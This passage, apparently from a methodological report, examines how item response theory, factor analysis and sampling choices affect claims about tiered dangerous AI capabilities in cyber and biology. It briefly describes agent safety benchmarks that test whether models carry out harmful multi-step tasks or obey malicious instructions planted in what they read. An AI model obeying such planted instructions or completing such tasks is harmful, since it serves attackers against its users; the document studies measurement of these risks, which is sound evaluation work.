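| Cyber specialist | 2 | −2 | 88% | 12% | 50% | 26% |
| Biology specialist | −2 | 2 | 12% | 88% | 50% | 26% |
| All-rounder | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 53% |

All loadings and discriminations are 1. The pure tasks have a difficulty of 0, the compensatory task has a d of 0, and each part of the conjunctive task has a difficulty of −1. The compensatory formula gives all three AI models the same chance of passing the mixed task, but under the conjunctive formula the all-rounder is twice as likely to pass as either specialist.

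Suppose testers give these AI models ten pure cyber tasks and ten pure biology tasks, then fit the 1PL. Each AI model should pass about ten tasks. In the 1PL, the ability estimate depends only on the number of passes, so all three would get an ability of about 0 and a predicted 50% chance of passing each task. For the specialists, each prediction would be off by 38 percentage points.

The estimate also depends on the mix of tasks. With 15 cyber tasks and five biology tasks, the cyber specialist should pass about 14 and the biology specialist about six, so a one-ability fit would rank the cyber specialist far higher. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, warn that domains with more questions can dominate a single score for all domains.

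A single score is a better summary when the abilities rise together. Ackerman (1987), in *A Comparison Study of the Unidimensional IRT Estimation…*, simulated 1,000 test-takers, each with two abilities, on 40 tasks, then fitted a one-ability model to the results. The estimated ability correlated about equally with both true abilities, at 0.59 when the two were unrelated and 0.95 when they correlated at 0.9.

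Ackerman also describes an earlier simulation in which easy tasks drew on one ability and hard tasks on another. Test-takers differed mainly in the first ability at the lower end of the fitted scale and mainly in the second at the upper end. On a scale built from tests for biology tiers, differences between models could likewise reflect how well they teach novices at the lower end and how well they design new threats at the upper end. Ackerman's own data showed the effect with only one of two fitting programs, and only when the abilities were nearly unrelated.

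It can be hard to tell from test results whether tasks are compensatory or conjunctive. *Partially-compensatory multi-dimensional IRT models* reports simulations in which the true formula was a product or included an interaction between abilities. Standard measures of fit sometimes favoured the compensatory formula, even though the true formula predicted the chances of passing most accurately. Ackerman found that matched versions of the two formulas differed mostly for combinations of abilities that few test-takers had. In safety testing, the test-takers with those rare combinations may include the specialists.

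### Skills as a checklist

Some IRT models treat each skill as something an AI model either has or lacks. In the DINA model (short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate"), a task requires every skill on its list. The lists form a table called a Q-matrix, in which qⱼₖ is 1 if task j requires skill k and 0 if it doesn't. If αₖ is 1 for an AI model that has skill k and 0 for one that lacks it, then

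ηⱼ = α₁^qⱼ₁ × α₂^qⱼ₂ × … × αₖ^qⱼₖ

is 1 only when the AI model has every skill that task j requires. It then passes with probability 1 − sⱼ, where sⱼ is the chance of a slip. Otherwise, it passes with probability gⱼ, the chance of a lucky guess.

Suppose three cyber tasks require these skills:

- Task A: finding a flaw
- Task B: finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it
- Task C: finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it, and avoiding detection

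Apart from slips and guesses, any AI model that passes C will also pass A and B, even if the three skills are unrelated. The tasks form a Guttman scale even though they depend on three abilities. The order would disappear if C required only the skill of avoiding detection. So capabilities within a domain can be ordered without a single underlying ability, as long as harder tasks require all the skills that easier ones do.

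A related model, DINO, replaces "and" with "or", so that any one of the listed skills is enough. OpenAI's Critical tiers work this way.

*Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and Gu, 2026) applied DINA to 2,765 language models and 903 hard mathematics questions. The researchers chose DINA because multi-step problems often need several skills at once. A computer program grouped the questions by the similarity of their text and solutions, which gave 28 groups and a draft Q-matrix. The researchers then used the models' answers to revise the matrix. With 28 skills there are more than 268 million possible combinations, so they estimated each model's skills directly instead of considering every combination. With only a few dozen AI models, testers would need a much shorter list of skills.

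### Exploratory and confirmatory fits

In an exploratory fit, any task can draw on any ability, and the researcher estimates the loadings from the data. In a confirmatory fit, the researcher decides in advance which abilities each task draws on and sets the other loadings to zero.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, used both exploratory and confirmatory fits on the results of 81 AI models on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. With three abilities, their exploratory fit had 2,631 parameters (numbers estimated from the data). A confirmatory fit had only 1,039, because each request drew on just one ability. Having fewer parameters makes the estimates much more manageable with so few AI models.

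A confirmatory fit suits a specific question, such as whether cyber and biology are separate abilities. A tester can assign each task to its domain, fit two abilities, and estimate the correlation between them. If the correlation is close to 1, a single ability would fit the data nearly as well. But this approach can't reveal a grouping that nobody thought of. For example, the tasks might divide into written questions and practical exercises rather than by domain.

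Factor analysis applies the same idea to whole-test scores, such as the percentage of questions that an AI model answers correctly on each benchmark. It uses a straight line instead of a curve:

Score on test j = λⱼ₁θ₁ + λⱼ₂θ₂ + … + λⱼₖθₖ + error

Each λ is a loading. Chen and colleagues show that if an AI model has a hidden continuous score on each task, and passes the task whenever that score reaches a cut-off, then a factor model of the hidden scores gives an IRT model of the passes.

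With a single factor and standardised scores, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose two cyber tests each have a loading of 0.8, based on their correlations with tests in other fields. Their correlation with each other should then be 0.64. If it is actually 0.85, the tests share something besides that factor, perhaps a separate cyber ability.

Factor analysis is useful for comparing AI models because it can work from whole-test scores, and developers often don't publish the results for each question. But whole-test scores hide any mixture of abilities within a test.

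### Choosing the number of abilities

Researchers have several criteria for choosing the number of abilities, and these can disagree because they test for different things. *Parallel analysis* tests whether each dimension is stronger than chance would produce. The researcher calculates the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between tasks. These measure how much variation lies along each main dimension. The researcher then does the same for random data of the same size and keeps the dimensions with larger eigenvalues than the random ones.

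Briggs ran parallel analysis on 4,493 students' answers to 20 questions, ten on the parts of words and ten on processing sentences. It suggested seven factors, or three with a slightly different calculation. But the first eigenvalue was so much larger than the second that Briggs thought the test could also be considered essentially one-dimensional. With thousands of test-takers, even very small dimensions can exceed what chance would produce.

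*Fit indices* measure how closely a fitted model reproduces the correlations in the data. Two common ones start from χ², a measure of misfit, and df, the degrees of freedom, which fall as the number of parameters rises:

RMSEA = √((χ² − df) ÷ (df × (N − 1)))

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) ÷ (χ²₀ − df₀)

N is the number of test-takers, and χ²₀ and df₀ are the values for a baseline model in which all tasks are unrelated. A low RMSEA and a high CFI indicate a good fit. *Factor structure of post-operative quality of recovery questionnaire (QoR-15)* follows a common convention in treating an RMSEA above 0.08 or a CFI below 0.90 as unsatisfactory.

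The two indices can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a researcher fits a one-ability model to the results of 101 AI models on 12 tasks and gets a χ² of 90 with 54 degrees of freedom. The baseline, which assumes that the tasks are unrelated, has a χ² of 966 with 66 degrees of freedom. The RMSEA is 0.082, which is just too high, but the CFI is 0.96, which is well within the acceptable range. The one-ability model leaves noticeable errors but still fits far better than the baseline.

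*Information criteria* weigh the quality of the fit against the number of parameters. L is the likelihood, the probability that the fitted model gives to the observed results, k is here the number of parameters, and n is the sample size:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Lower AIC and BIC values are better. With any sizeable sample, BIC penalises each parameter more than AIC does, so it tends to favour models with fewer abilities.

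*Held-out prediction* is a more direct test. The researcher hides some of the results, fits the model to the rest, and checks how well it predicts the hidden ones. A common measure is log-loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual result. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time gives 0.69.

Stewart and colleagues report all of these criteria except the fit indices, and the criteria disagreed across their exploratory and one-ability fits. BIC was best for the model with one ability and a guessing floor, while AIC was best for the model with two abilities. Average log-loss was lowest with five or nine abilities, but it barely changed between two and ten.

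AIC and BIC differ here because BIC penalizes extra parameters more heavily. The two-ability fit has 479 more parameters than the one-ability fit with a guessing floor, and its −2 ln L is about 2,450 lower. AIC adds 2 for each extra parameter, or 958 in total, so the two-ability fit has the lower AIC. BIC adds about 10.2 for each, or nearly 4,900 in total, so the one-ability fit has the lower BIC.

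The figure of 10.2 comes from counting each of about 26,000 results as a separate observation. If the sample size were instead the number of AI models, 81, BIC would add only 4.4 for each parameter, about 2,100 in total, and would also favour two abilities. Neither count is clearly right, because results from the same AI model are related, and so are AI models from the same developer.

Statistics may also fail to find abilities that experts expect. In *Using Multidimensional Item Response Theory to Evaluate Educational and Psychological Tests*, Ackerman, Gierl and Walker (2003) asked two experienced reviewers to examine a 35-question mathematics test. The reviewers concluded that every question measured general mathematical ability and that six also measured spatial ability. The researchers then analysed 6,000 students' answers with DETECT, which checks whether students with the same score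 on the other questions tend to do well or badly on certain questions together. If they do, those questions may share an additional ability. The DETECT index was 0.13, where a value below 0.10 counts as one dimension and a value above 1.00 as strongly multidimensional. The six spatial questions never formed a group of their own. Ackerman and colleagues recommend first reviewing what each task requires, then using the statistics to test the review's conclusions.

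### Rotation

Even when researchers agree on the number of abilities, the data don't determine what those abilities are. In the compensatory formula, you can change the axes that describe the abilities and adjust the loadings to match without changing any predicted probability.

For example, you could replace cyber and biology with two new axes. "Overall ability" is the sum of cyber and biology divided by √2, and "cyber lean" is cyber minus biology, also divided by √2. The cyber specialist and the pure tasks from the earlier example then look like this:

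| | Cyber and biology | Overall ability and cyber lean |
|---|---|---|
| Loadings of a cyber task | 1 and 0 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| Loadings of a biology task | 0 and 1 | 0.71 and −0.71 |
| Abilities of the cyber specialist | 2 and −2 | 0 and 2.83 |
| Specialist's chance on the cyber task | 88% | 88% |
| Specialist's chance on the biology task | 12% | 12% |

One researcher could report two separate abilities, and another could report a general ability plus a relative strength in one domain. Both would be describing the same results, so model fit alone can't settle which description is true.

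Researchers usually rotate an exploratory fit to make its axes easier to interpret, with each task drawing mainly on one ability. Briggs's first fit to the reading test had negative loadings for nearly every question, as if better readers did worse. Varimax, a common rotation, changed one question's loadings from −1.90 and −0.50 to 1.13 and 1.61 without changing any predictions. Varimax keeps the abilities uncorrelated, while promax lets them correlate, which makes more sense for capabilities that tend to rise together. *Multidimensional Item Response Theory under General Latent Distributions* (2026) uses promax in its exploratory fits.

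A confirmatory fit usually avoids the problem because the zero loadings fix the axes in place. But the researcher chooses where to put the zeros, and the name given to an axis is still an interpretation. Tasks assigned to an axis named "biology" might instead measure the ability to read scientific papers.

### A general factor with specific factors

A bifactor model combines a single general ability with a smaller ability for each group of tasks. *Examining the Structure of Difficulties in Emotion Regulation Scale with Chinese Population* gives the usual formula. If each task belongs to one group, it becomes

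Score on task i = αᵢG + bᵢS + error

G is the general factor, S is the specific factor for the task's group, and αᵢ and bᵢ are the loadings. Researchers normally assume the general and specific factors are uncorrelated. In a dangerous-capability suite, G might be general reasoning, and each S would measure how much better or worse an AI model is in one domain than expected from its general ability.

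Several indices measure how dominant the general factor is. The explained common variance (ECV) is the general factor's share of the variation that tasks have in common. *The Bifactor Structure of the Emotion Expression Scale for Children* gives a rule of thumb that a one-factor model is reasonably accurate if ECV is above 0.70 and more than 70% of the pairs of questions come from different groups. Omega hierarchical is the share of variation in total scores that comes from the general factor. *The factor structure and subscale properties of the pain catastrophizing scale* takes a value above 0.80 as evidence that a questionnaire essentially measures one thing.

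A suite could meet all these standards and still support only some of the claims about tiers. Suppose it has ten tasks in each of five domains, and every task loads 0.8 on the general factor and 0.4 on its domain's factor. Then ECV is 0.80, 82% of task pairs come from different domains, and omega hierarchical is 0.95.

- *Order within a domain* could still hold. All the cyber tasks draw on the same mixture of general and specific ability, so they can lie on one scale.
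- *One index for all domains* would miss many dangerous AI models. Suppose the cyber threshold is one standard deviation above average cyber ability, and a developer uses the general factor instead, with its threshold also one standard deviation above average. If abilities follow a normal distribution, about 28% of the AI models above the cyber threshold would fall below the general one.
- *Order across domains* would depend on the distance between thresholds. If the biology threshold were two standard deviations higher than the cyber threshold, an AI model could cross it first only if its biology ability exceeded its cyber ability by more than two standard deviations. Fewer than one in 1,000 would have such a large gap. With the thresholds close together, reversals would be common.

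Xie and colleagues estimate a separate ability for each domain, then find the single general trait that lies closest to all of them. They measure how much the domains diverge by averaging √(1 − r²) across domains, where r is the correlation between a domain's ability and the general trait. This method doesn't assume that abilities follow a normal distribution, which is useful because AI models often fall into clusters.

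Clusters can also give reason to distrust a bifactor result. Strauss and Preacher, in *Single-level bifactor models as implicit multilevel factor models without a bifactor structure*, note that researchers are known to end up with bifactor models too often, and examine whether ignored clusters could be responsible. Many AI models share a developer or derive from the same system, so an apparent general factor could partly reflect differences between families of AI models.

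## How the choice of models and data can create or hide dimensions

H, factor loadings and the estimated number of abilities all depend on which AI models are in the sample. Researchers usually have to rely on the models a leaderboard lists, including near-copies, and on scores that others have published. Such a sample can make separate abilities look like one scale, or one ability look like several.

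### Old and new models in one sample

The ten invented models that took tasks A, B and C had an H of 0.355, barely enough for a weak scale. Suppose testers add five old models that fail all three tasks and five new ones that pass all three:

| Pair | Observed errors | Expected, 10 models | Expected, 20 models | H, 10 models | H, 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0 | 0.71 |
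| A and C | 0 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| All pairs | 2 | 3.1 | 10.3 | 0.355 | 0.81 |

The tasks now form a strong scale and meet all of Mokken's requirements, even though the tasks and the original ten models' results haven't changed. The added models can't produce Guttman errors, because each one passes or fails every task. But they raise the number of errors expected by chance, so the two real errors count for less. This happens because each added old model fails the easier task in every pair, and each added new model passes the harder one.

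Narrowing the range of models has the opposite effect. If testers drop the three original models that passed every task or failed every task, the remaining seven have an H of −0.75. All seven passed one or two tasks, and among models with such similar totals, a pass on one task tends to come with a failure on another. Picking models by overall score can therefore create an apparent trade-off between abilities.

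The wider sample is also less useful to a developer who wants to skip the harder tests for a new model that failed task A. Among the original ten models, two failed A, and one of those two passed B. Among the twenty, one of the seven that failed A passed B, but the proportion is lower only because the wider sample adds five very weak models, whose results are no evidence of how a new model would do.

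Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, warns that benchmarks tend to correlate more with each other when they cover models released over a long period, especially if few models have been tested. METR's Time Horizons test covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models released that far apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

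One remedy is to compare only models from the same period. Another is to keep all the models and subtract the trend over time. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) took the second approach, using a leaderboard that runs every model in the same way. The sample had 96 configurations, each one model at one reasoning setting, with scores on twelve benchmarks. In an analysis with three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation. After Zhu removed the linear trend between each benchmark's scores and release date, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. But the 95% interval for this fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so the sample is too small to show whether release dates had inflated the factor's share.

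Later models are better, so subtracting the trend removes real progress as well as any artefact. We can use the adjusted figures to check whether models of the same age differ along one dimension. This matters when a developer compares its new model with current competitors, but much less when it compares the model with one from three years ago.

### Size as a hidden cause

Bigger models tend to do better at everything, so a general factor could partly reflect size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, argues that the dominant factor in ordinary factor analyses mostly reflects size. Kearns studied 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. The analysis used their scores on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles ranging from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled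 objects.

An ordinary analysis with five factors gave one that held 72% of the shared variation. Model size, measured by the number of parameters in the neural network, accounted for about 47% of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes size a cause of each ability:

θₖ = wₖ log n + rₖ

Here n is the number of parameters, wₖ measures how strongly size affects ability k, and rₖ is the part of the ability that size doesn't explain. The usual factor formula then applies to the five abilities, except that log((score − c) ÷ (1 − score)), up to a rescaling, replaces each task score, where c is the score expected from guessing. This turns an S-shaped relationship between ability and score into a straight line. In this analysis, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation, and Kearns concludes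 that the single dominant factor was illusory.

The results don't support such a strong conclusion. The structured model changes two things at once, and the split seems to come from transforming the scores. When Kearns transformed the scores but left size out, the three largest factors held 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. The measures of fit are mixed too:

| Analysis of transformed scores | CFI | RMSEA | AIC | BIC |
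|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without size | 0.984 | 0.062 | 222,038 | 222,703 |
| With size | 0.978 | 0.068 | 218,743 | 219,439 |

Including size makes CFI and RMSEA slightly worse and AIC and BIC better. But AIC and BIC improve whenever size predicts scores well enough, whether or not a general ability exists. Subtracting each task's fitted relationship with size lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, so much of the correlation remains after accounting for size.

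Kearns also tested prediction by hiding one task at a time and estimating models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns fitted the relationship between those abilities and the hidden task on the 80% of models that scored lowest on it, then used it to predict the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for abilities from a principal component analysis, and 3.561 for size alone. The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and a single task accounts for about 70% of it.

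A larger analysis of the same leaderboard supports the opposite conclusion. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) fitted a general ability and six benchmark-specific ones to the results of more than 4,000 models, and let size affect each ability separately. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the general ability by 1.05 units. Its effects on the specific abilities ranged from −0.08 to 0.52 and were much less stable. Size seems to work mainly by raising a general ability, so the fact that the general factor follows size doesn't show that the factor is an illusion.

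Testers therefore need to control for size if they want to know whether models of the same size have different strengths, but not if they want to know how well one score predicts another across small and large models. A careful study would report results with and without the control. However, developers mostly don't publish the number of parameters for the most advanced models, which is why Zhu used release dates.

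### Few models, and near-copies

A dangerous-capability suite can easily include hundreds of tasks but be run on only a few dozen models. With 50 models and 200 tasks, the results can vary along at most 49 dimensions, however many abilities the tasks draw on. One unusual model can also affect the correlations between all 200 tasks.

Smaller samples are even harder to interpret. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first principal component explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. The drop could mean that models have become more specialised, though Krakauer says that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. Four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so the first component would explain at least a third of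 the variation, and usually more, even if the benchmarks were unrelated.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) saw a result from a small sample disappear. They put up to 22 models through four safety tests for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what other agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks with several steps. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in the material it reads.

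With seven models, there seemed to be a trade-off between two safety scores. Models that were better at recognising harmless records in R-Judge completed more of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, and the correlation between the scores was −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about what two unrelated rankings of seven models would give. Even with all 18, leaving out one developer's models could move the correlation as low as −0.22 or as high as 0.39.

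The correlation between MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and R-Judge scores for recognising harmless records shrank in the same way, from 0.85 among the first nine models to 0.16 among 20. When Wang and colleagues ran a parallel analysis on 18 models and five variables, it retained no factors. They consider the sample too small to support any claim about underlying abilities, so they don't conclude that the tests have nothing in common.

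A long list of models may contain few independent ones. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Suppose someone makes two fine-tuned versions of each of the ten invented models, and every version gets the same results as its original. H stays at 0.355, but the sample grows to 30 models, and the scale would pass the significance test it failed with ten.

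Including one popular specialist model and its fine-tuned versions can lower H so much that the tasks no longer appear to form a single scale. Model X passed task B and failed the easier task A. If testers add five fine-tuned versions of X with the same results, B becomes the easier task overall and H falls to 0.01.

Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping one version of each base model, or by estimating an effect for each family or contributor. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues found that the identity of a model's submitter accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, twice as much as the model's architecture. It is hard to predict in which direction the correction will move the results. When Zhu kept one configuration per base model, the first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 90.2%, and the effect of subtracting the date trend grew from 14.9 to 24.1 points.

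Small or clustered samples can also make item response theory results unreliable. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated test results under 18,000 conditions based on six real benchmarks, then analysed them with four estimation tools. The classical tools could become impractical on large benchmarks, while the faster ones could give unreliable rankings and estimates of task properties when there were few models or when abilities were far from normally distributed. Researchers can check their own analysis by simulating data from the fitted formula and seeing whether the method recovers the values they put in.

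### Tasks that everyone passes or fails

A task that every model passes, or every model fails, gives no information about order. This matters for the highest tiers. If no model in a sample has passed the upper-tier test, Guttman errors are impossible, so the observed and expected numbers of errors are both zero and H is undefined. A developer therefore can't cite the lack of errors as evidence that models always reach the lower tier first.

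Tasks that nearly every model passes are almost as unhelpful. Suppose 99 of 100 models pass an easy task and 30 pass a hard one. We would expect only 0.3 errors by chance. H is 1 if the one model that failed the easy task also failed the hard one, but −2.3 if it passed the hard one, perhaps because the grading software made a mistake on the easy one.

Estimates in item response theory fail at the same extremes. According to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a task's estimated difficulty approaches positive or negative infinity if the task is too hard or too easy to separate the models. Its estimated discrimination grows without limit if the task separates them perfectly, meaning that every model above some level passes and every model below it fails. So the tasks that would best fit a Guttman scale are among the hardest to fit with these formulas, particularly when there are few models.

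Saturation can also create a false dimension. As Krakauer notes, scores hardly vary among models near a benchmark's ceiling. The differences that remain may come mostly from chance and badly marked questions. That would lower the benchmark's correlation with other tests and make it seem to measure a separate ability. Testers can avoid this by choosing tasks that a fair share of current models pass and a fair share fail. They should keep tasks that no current model can pass in the suite for future models, but leave them out of the calculation for now.

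The scoring rule can matter as much as the choice of tasks. In R-Judge, Wang and colleagues found that the share of harmless records a model recognised had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU, but the average of its accuracy on harmless and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71. Depending on the scoring rule, the ability to judge safety can therefore look largely separate from general knowledge or closely tied to it. R-Judge's official score, F1, has a different flaw, because a program that labels every record unsafe gets 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

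### Missing scores

Most tables of benchmark scores have large gaps. Krakauer's table covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but only 42% of its cells contain a score, and only 21% of the models have a score for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Older models haven't been tested on the newer benchmarks, and developers rarely run the older benchmarks on new models.

If researchers calculate the correlation between each pair of tests using whichever models took both, each correlation may come from a different group of models, and the correlations may be inconsistent with each other. For example, biology scores could correlate at 0.9 with both cyber and persuasion scores, while cyber and persuasion scores correlate at −0.9 with each other. No single set of models could produce all three correlations, so a factor analysis of them would be meaningless.

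Filling in missing scores can make capabilities look more or less correlated than they are. Suppose biology and cyber scores correlate at 0.50, all models have a biology score, and a random 80% lack a cyber score. If a researcher fills each gap with the cyber score that the biology score predicts, the correlation rises to 0.79. If the researcher uses the average cyber score instead, it falls to 0.22.

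Zhu avoided the distortion from filling gaps by using only configurations with all twelve scores. This left just 96 of 548 configurations, and fully tested configurations are mostly recent and strong. Another option is to try the full range of values a missing score could take. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate test of harmful compliance, after adjusting for general knowledge, but two models had no AgentHarm score. When they tried a fine grid of possible scores for those two models, the correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78.

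Missing data can also look like a failure. On SWE-bench Verified, an attempt that produces no answer counts as unsolved. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, compared the task-by-task files for 41 entries with their reported overall scores and found two broken files. One marked every task as unsolved for an entry with a reported score of 69.6%. Including the two files would have increased one of the study's main estimates more than fivefold.

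### The tools around a model

Tests of hacking or autonomy usually measure more than the AI model. A scaffold is the program around the model that gives it tools, instructions and further attempts. Bulut estimated how much scaffolds matter by treating the ability of a coding agent as a sum:

Ability = model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect

The pair effect measures how much better or worse a model does in a particular scaffold than the other two effects predict. It also includes random variation between runs.

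| Data | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, overlapping runs only | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The first row is the least reliable, because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, so the data can barely separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. The second row covers only models that ran in at least two scaffolds, and scaffolds that ran at least two models. That leaves ten models and ten scaffolds, and the 95% interval for the scaffold's share still runs from 2% to 39%. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, has much more overlap between models and scaffolds.

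The effect of pairing a particular model with a particular scaffold is small on average but can be large in individual cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with one company's scaffold. GPT-4o scored 26% with that scaffold and 38% to 39% with two others.

Scaffolds could make one ability look like two. Suppose a single ability fully determined how well models do in both biology and cyber, but only the cyber tests used scaffolds. If scaffolds varied as they do in the overlapping SWE-bench runs, and their quality were unrelated to the model's ability, biology and cyber scores would correlate at √0.81, or 0.90, instead of 1. With the shares for all runs, the correlation would be 0.73. A researcher could easily mistake the lower correlation for evidence of a separate cyber ability. Scaffolds could also make separate abilities look like one if the companies with the best models also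 built the best scaffolds for every domain, because the scores would then rise together partly because of the scaffolds.

The remedy is to run every model in the same reference scaffold. Terminal-Bench has one, and Bulut found that model effects estimated without that scaffold correlated at 0.95 with the models' abilities in it. But a reference scaffold may not show everything a model can do. Testers who need to know whether a model has crossed a threshold should also run it in the best scaffold available for it, and leave those results out of the analysis of dimensions.

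### A specification for a sound test

The main sample should contain models released within about a year of each other, from as many developers as possible, with only one version of each base model. Older models can be analyzed separately. Testers should choose models without looking at their scores and, where possible, use versions that don't refuse, since a refusal can look like a lack of ability. They also need many models to rule out exceptions, meaning models that fail the lower-tier test but pass the upper one. If 30 independent models fail the lower-tier test and none passes the upper one, the true rate of exceptions could still be about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 such models, so for now it is easier to find exceptions than to rule them out.

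Each tier in each domain needs several tasks, with separate starting points so that a failure at one step doesn't block the next. The analysis should include only tasks that roughly 10% to 90% of the sampled models pass. All models should get the same scaffold, budget and number of attempts. Testers should check the grading by hand wherever a model fails an easier task and passes a harder one. They should also publish the result of every task, or share it with outside researchers if publication would be dangerous. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) explains that researchers can use such data to check whether a benchmark measures the intended ability or something else, such as the format of the questions.

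Before seeing any results, testers should fix the scoring rules, the number of abilities they will compare and how large an exception must be to matter. They should then run the analysis with and without adjusting for release date and, where known, model size, and rerun it leaving out each developer's models in turn. They should also rerun it with the tasks' domain labels shuffled. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues found that flexible formulas could fit well even after they had assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so a good fit is evidence of separate domains only if it gets clearly worse after shuffling.

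Finally, testers should check how well a general score predicts results in a domain that wasn't used to calculate it. Zhu's study shows why they should do this as well as factor analysis. Parallel analysis found only one factor in the twelve benchmarks. But when Zhu hid each of the four benchmarks of professional and agentic work in turn, three factors from the remaining eleven explained 81% of the variation in the hidden benchmark's scores, compared with 77% for a simple average. The three factors predicted better than the average with linear methods but worse with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. Because Zhu hid one benchmark at a time, related benchmarks could still help with the prediction, so a test of whether one index is enough should hide a whole domain at once.

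## What general benchmarks show: one large dimension and several smaller ones

Far more AI models have scores on general benchmarks, such as those for knowledge, mathematics and coding, than on tests of dangerous capabilities. Researchers who analyse the general benchmark scores usually find a large general factor. They disagree about how much of the variation it explains and whether the rest follows any pattern.

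### From three factors to one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) ran an early factor analysis of 29 models' scores on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad collection of language tests. They settled on three factors. Comprehension accounted for 33% of the variation in scores, language modelling (predicting the next words of a text) for 31%, and reasoning for 17%. The factors correlated with each other at 0.22 to 0.51.

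The fit was poor (CFI 0.70, RMSEA 0.26), which isn't surprising with almost as many tasks as models. More than half the models came from just two developers, OpenAI and Cohere. The language-modelling factor has little bearing on safety, because dangerous-capability suites test whether a model can do a task, not how well it predicts raw text.

Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from a public repository, removed near-copies until 591 remained, and analysed scores on 12 tests. They found a general factor and a smaller factor for specialised knowledge and reading, and got very similar results with looser filters that left 1,599 or 2,415 models. According to Krakauer, the general factor accounted for around 66% of the variation. In people, the general factor usually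 accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in test performance.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues looked for separate factors and allowed them to correlate, while Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor with smaller ones beneath it. Three correlated abilities can also be described as one general ability plus three relative strengths, just as cyber and biology abilities could be described as overall ability plus a lean toward cyber.

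More recent work supports a single dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported only one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76.

But the same researchers found a skill that this factor doesn't seem to capture. They gave ten models a visual version of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which you work out the missing piece of a pattern. Scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. The correlation with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract puzzles, was 0.87, although only six models had scores on both. The samples are tiny, but they show how a general factor can look complete because nobody included tests that correlate weakly with it.

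### Whether the general factor is weakening

If developers have begun to specialise, the general factor should account for less of the variation among newer models. Krakauer tested this on five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Among the 19 models with all five scores, the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variation, and 77% after Krakauer subtracted the trend over time.

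Krakauer also compared two periods with seven models in each. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among models from April to September 2024. This is better evidence of a decline than the drop to 64%, which was based on only four models. Krakauer attributes the decline to developers pursuing different designs.

The difference between the 92% and 77% shares could be due to chance, because seven models are still very few. The shares imply average correlations between benchmarks of about 0.90 and 0.71, and with seven models, the 95% interval around a single correlation of 0.90 runs from roughly 0.46 to 0.99. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the periods, and scores near a ceiling correlate less. No second component passed parallel analysis in either period or in the full sample.

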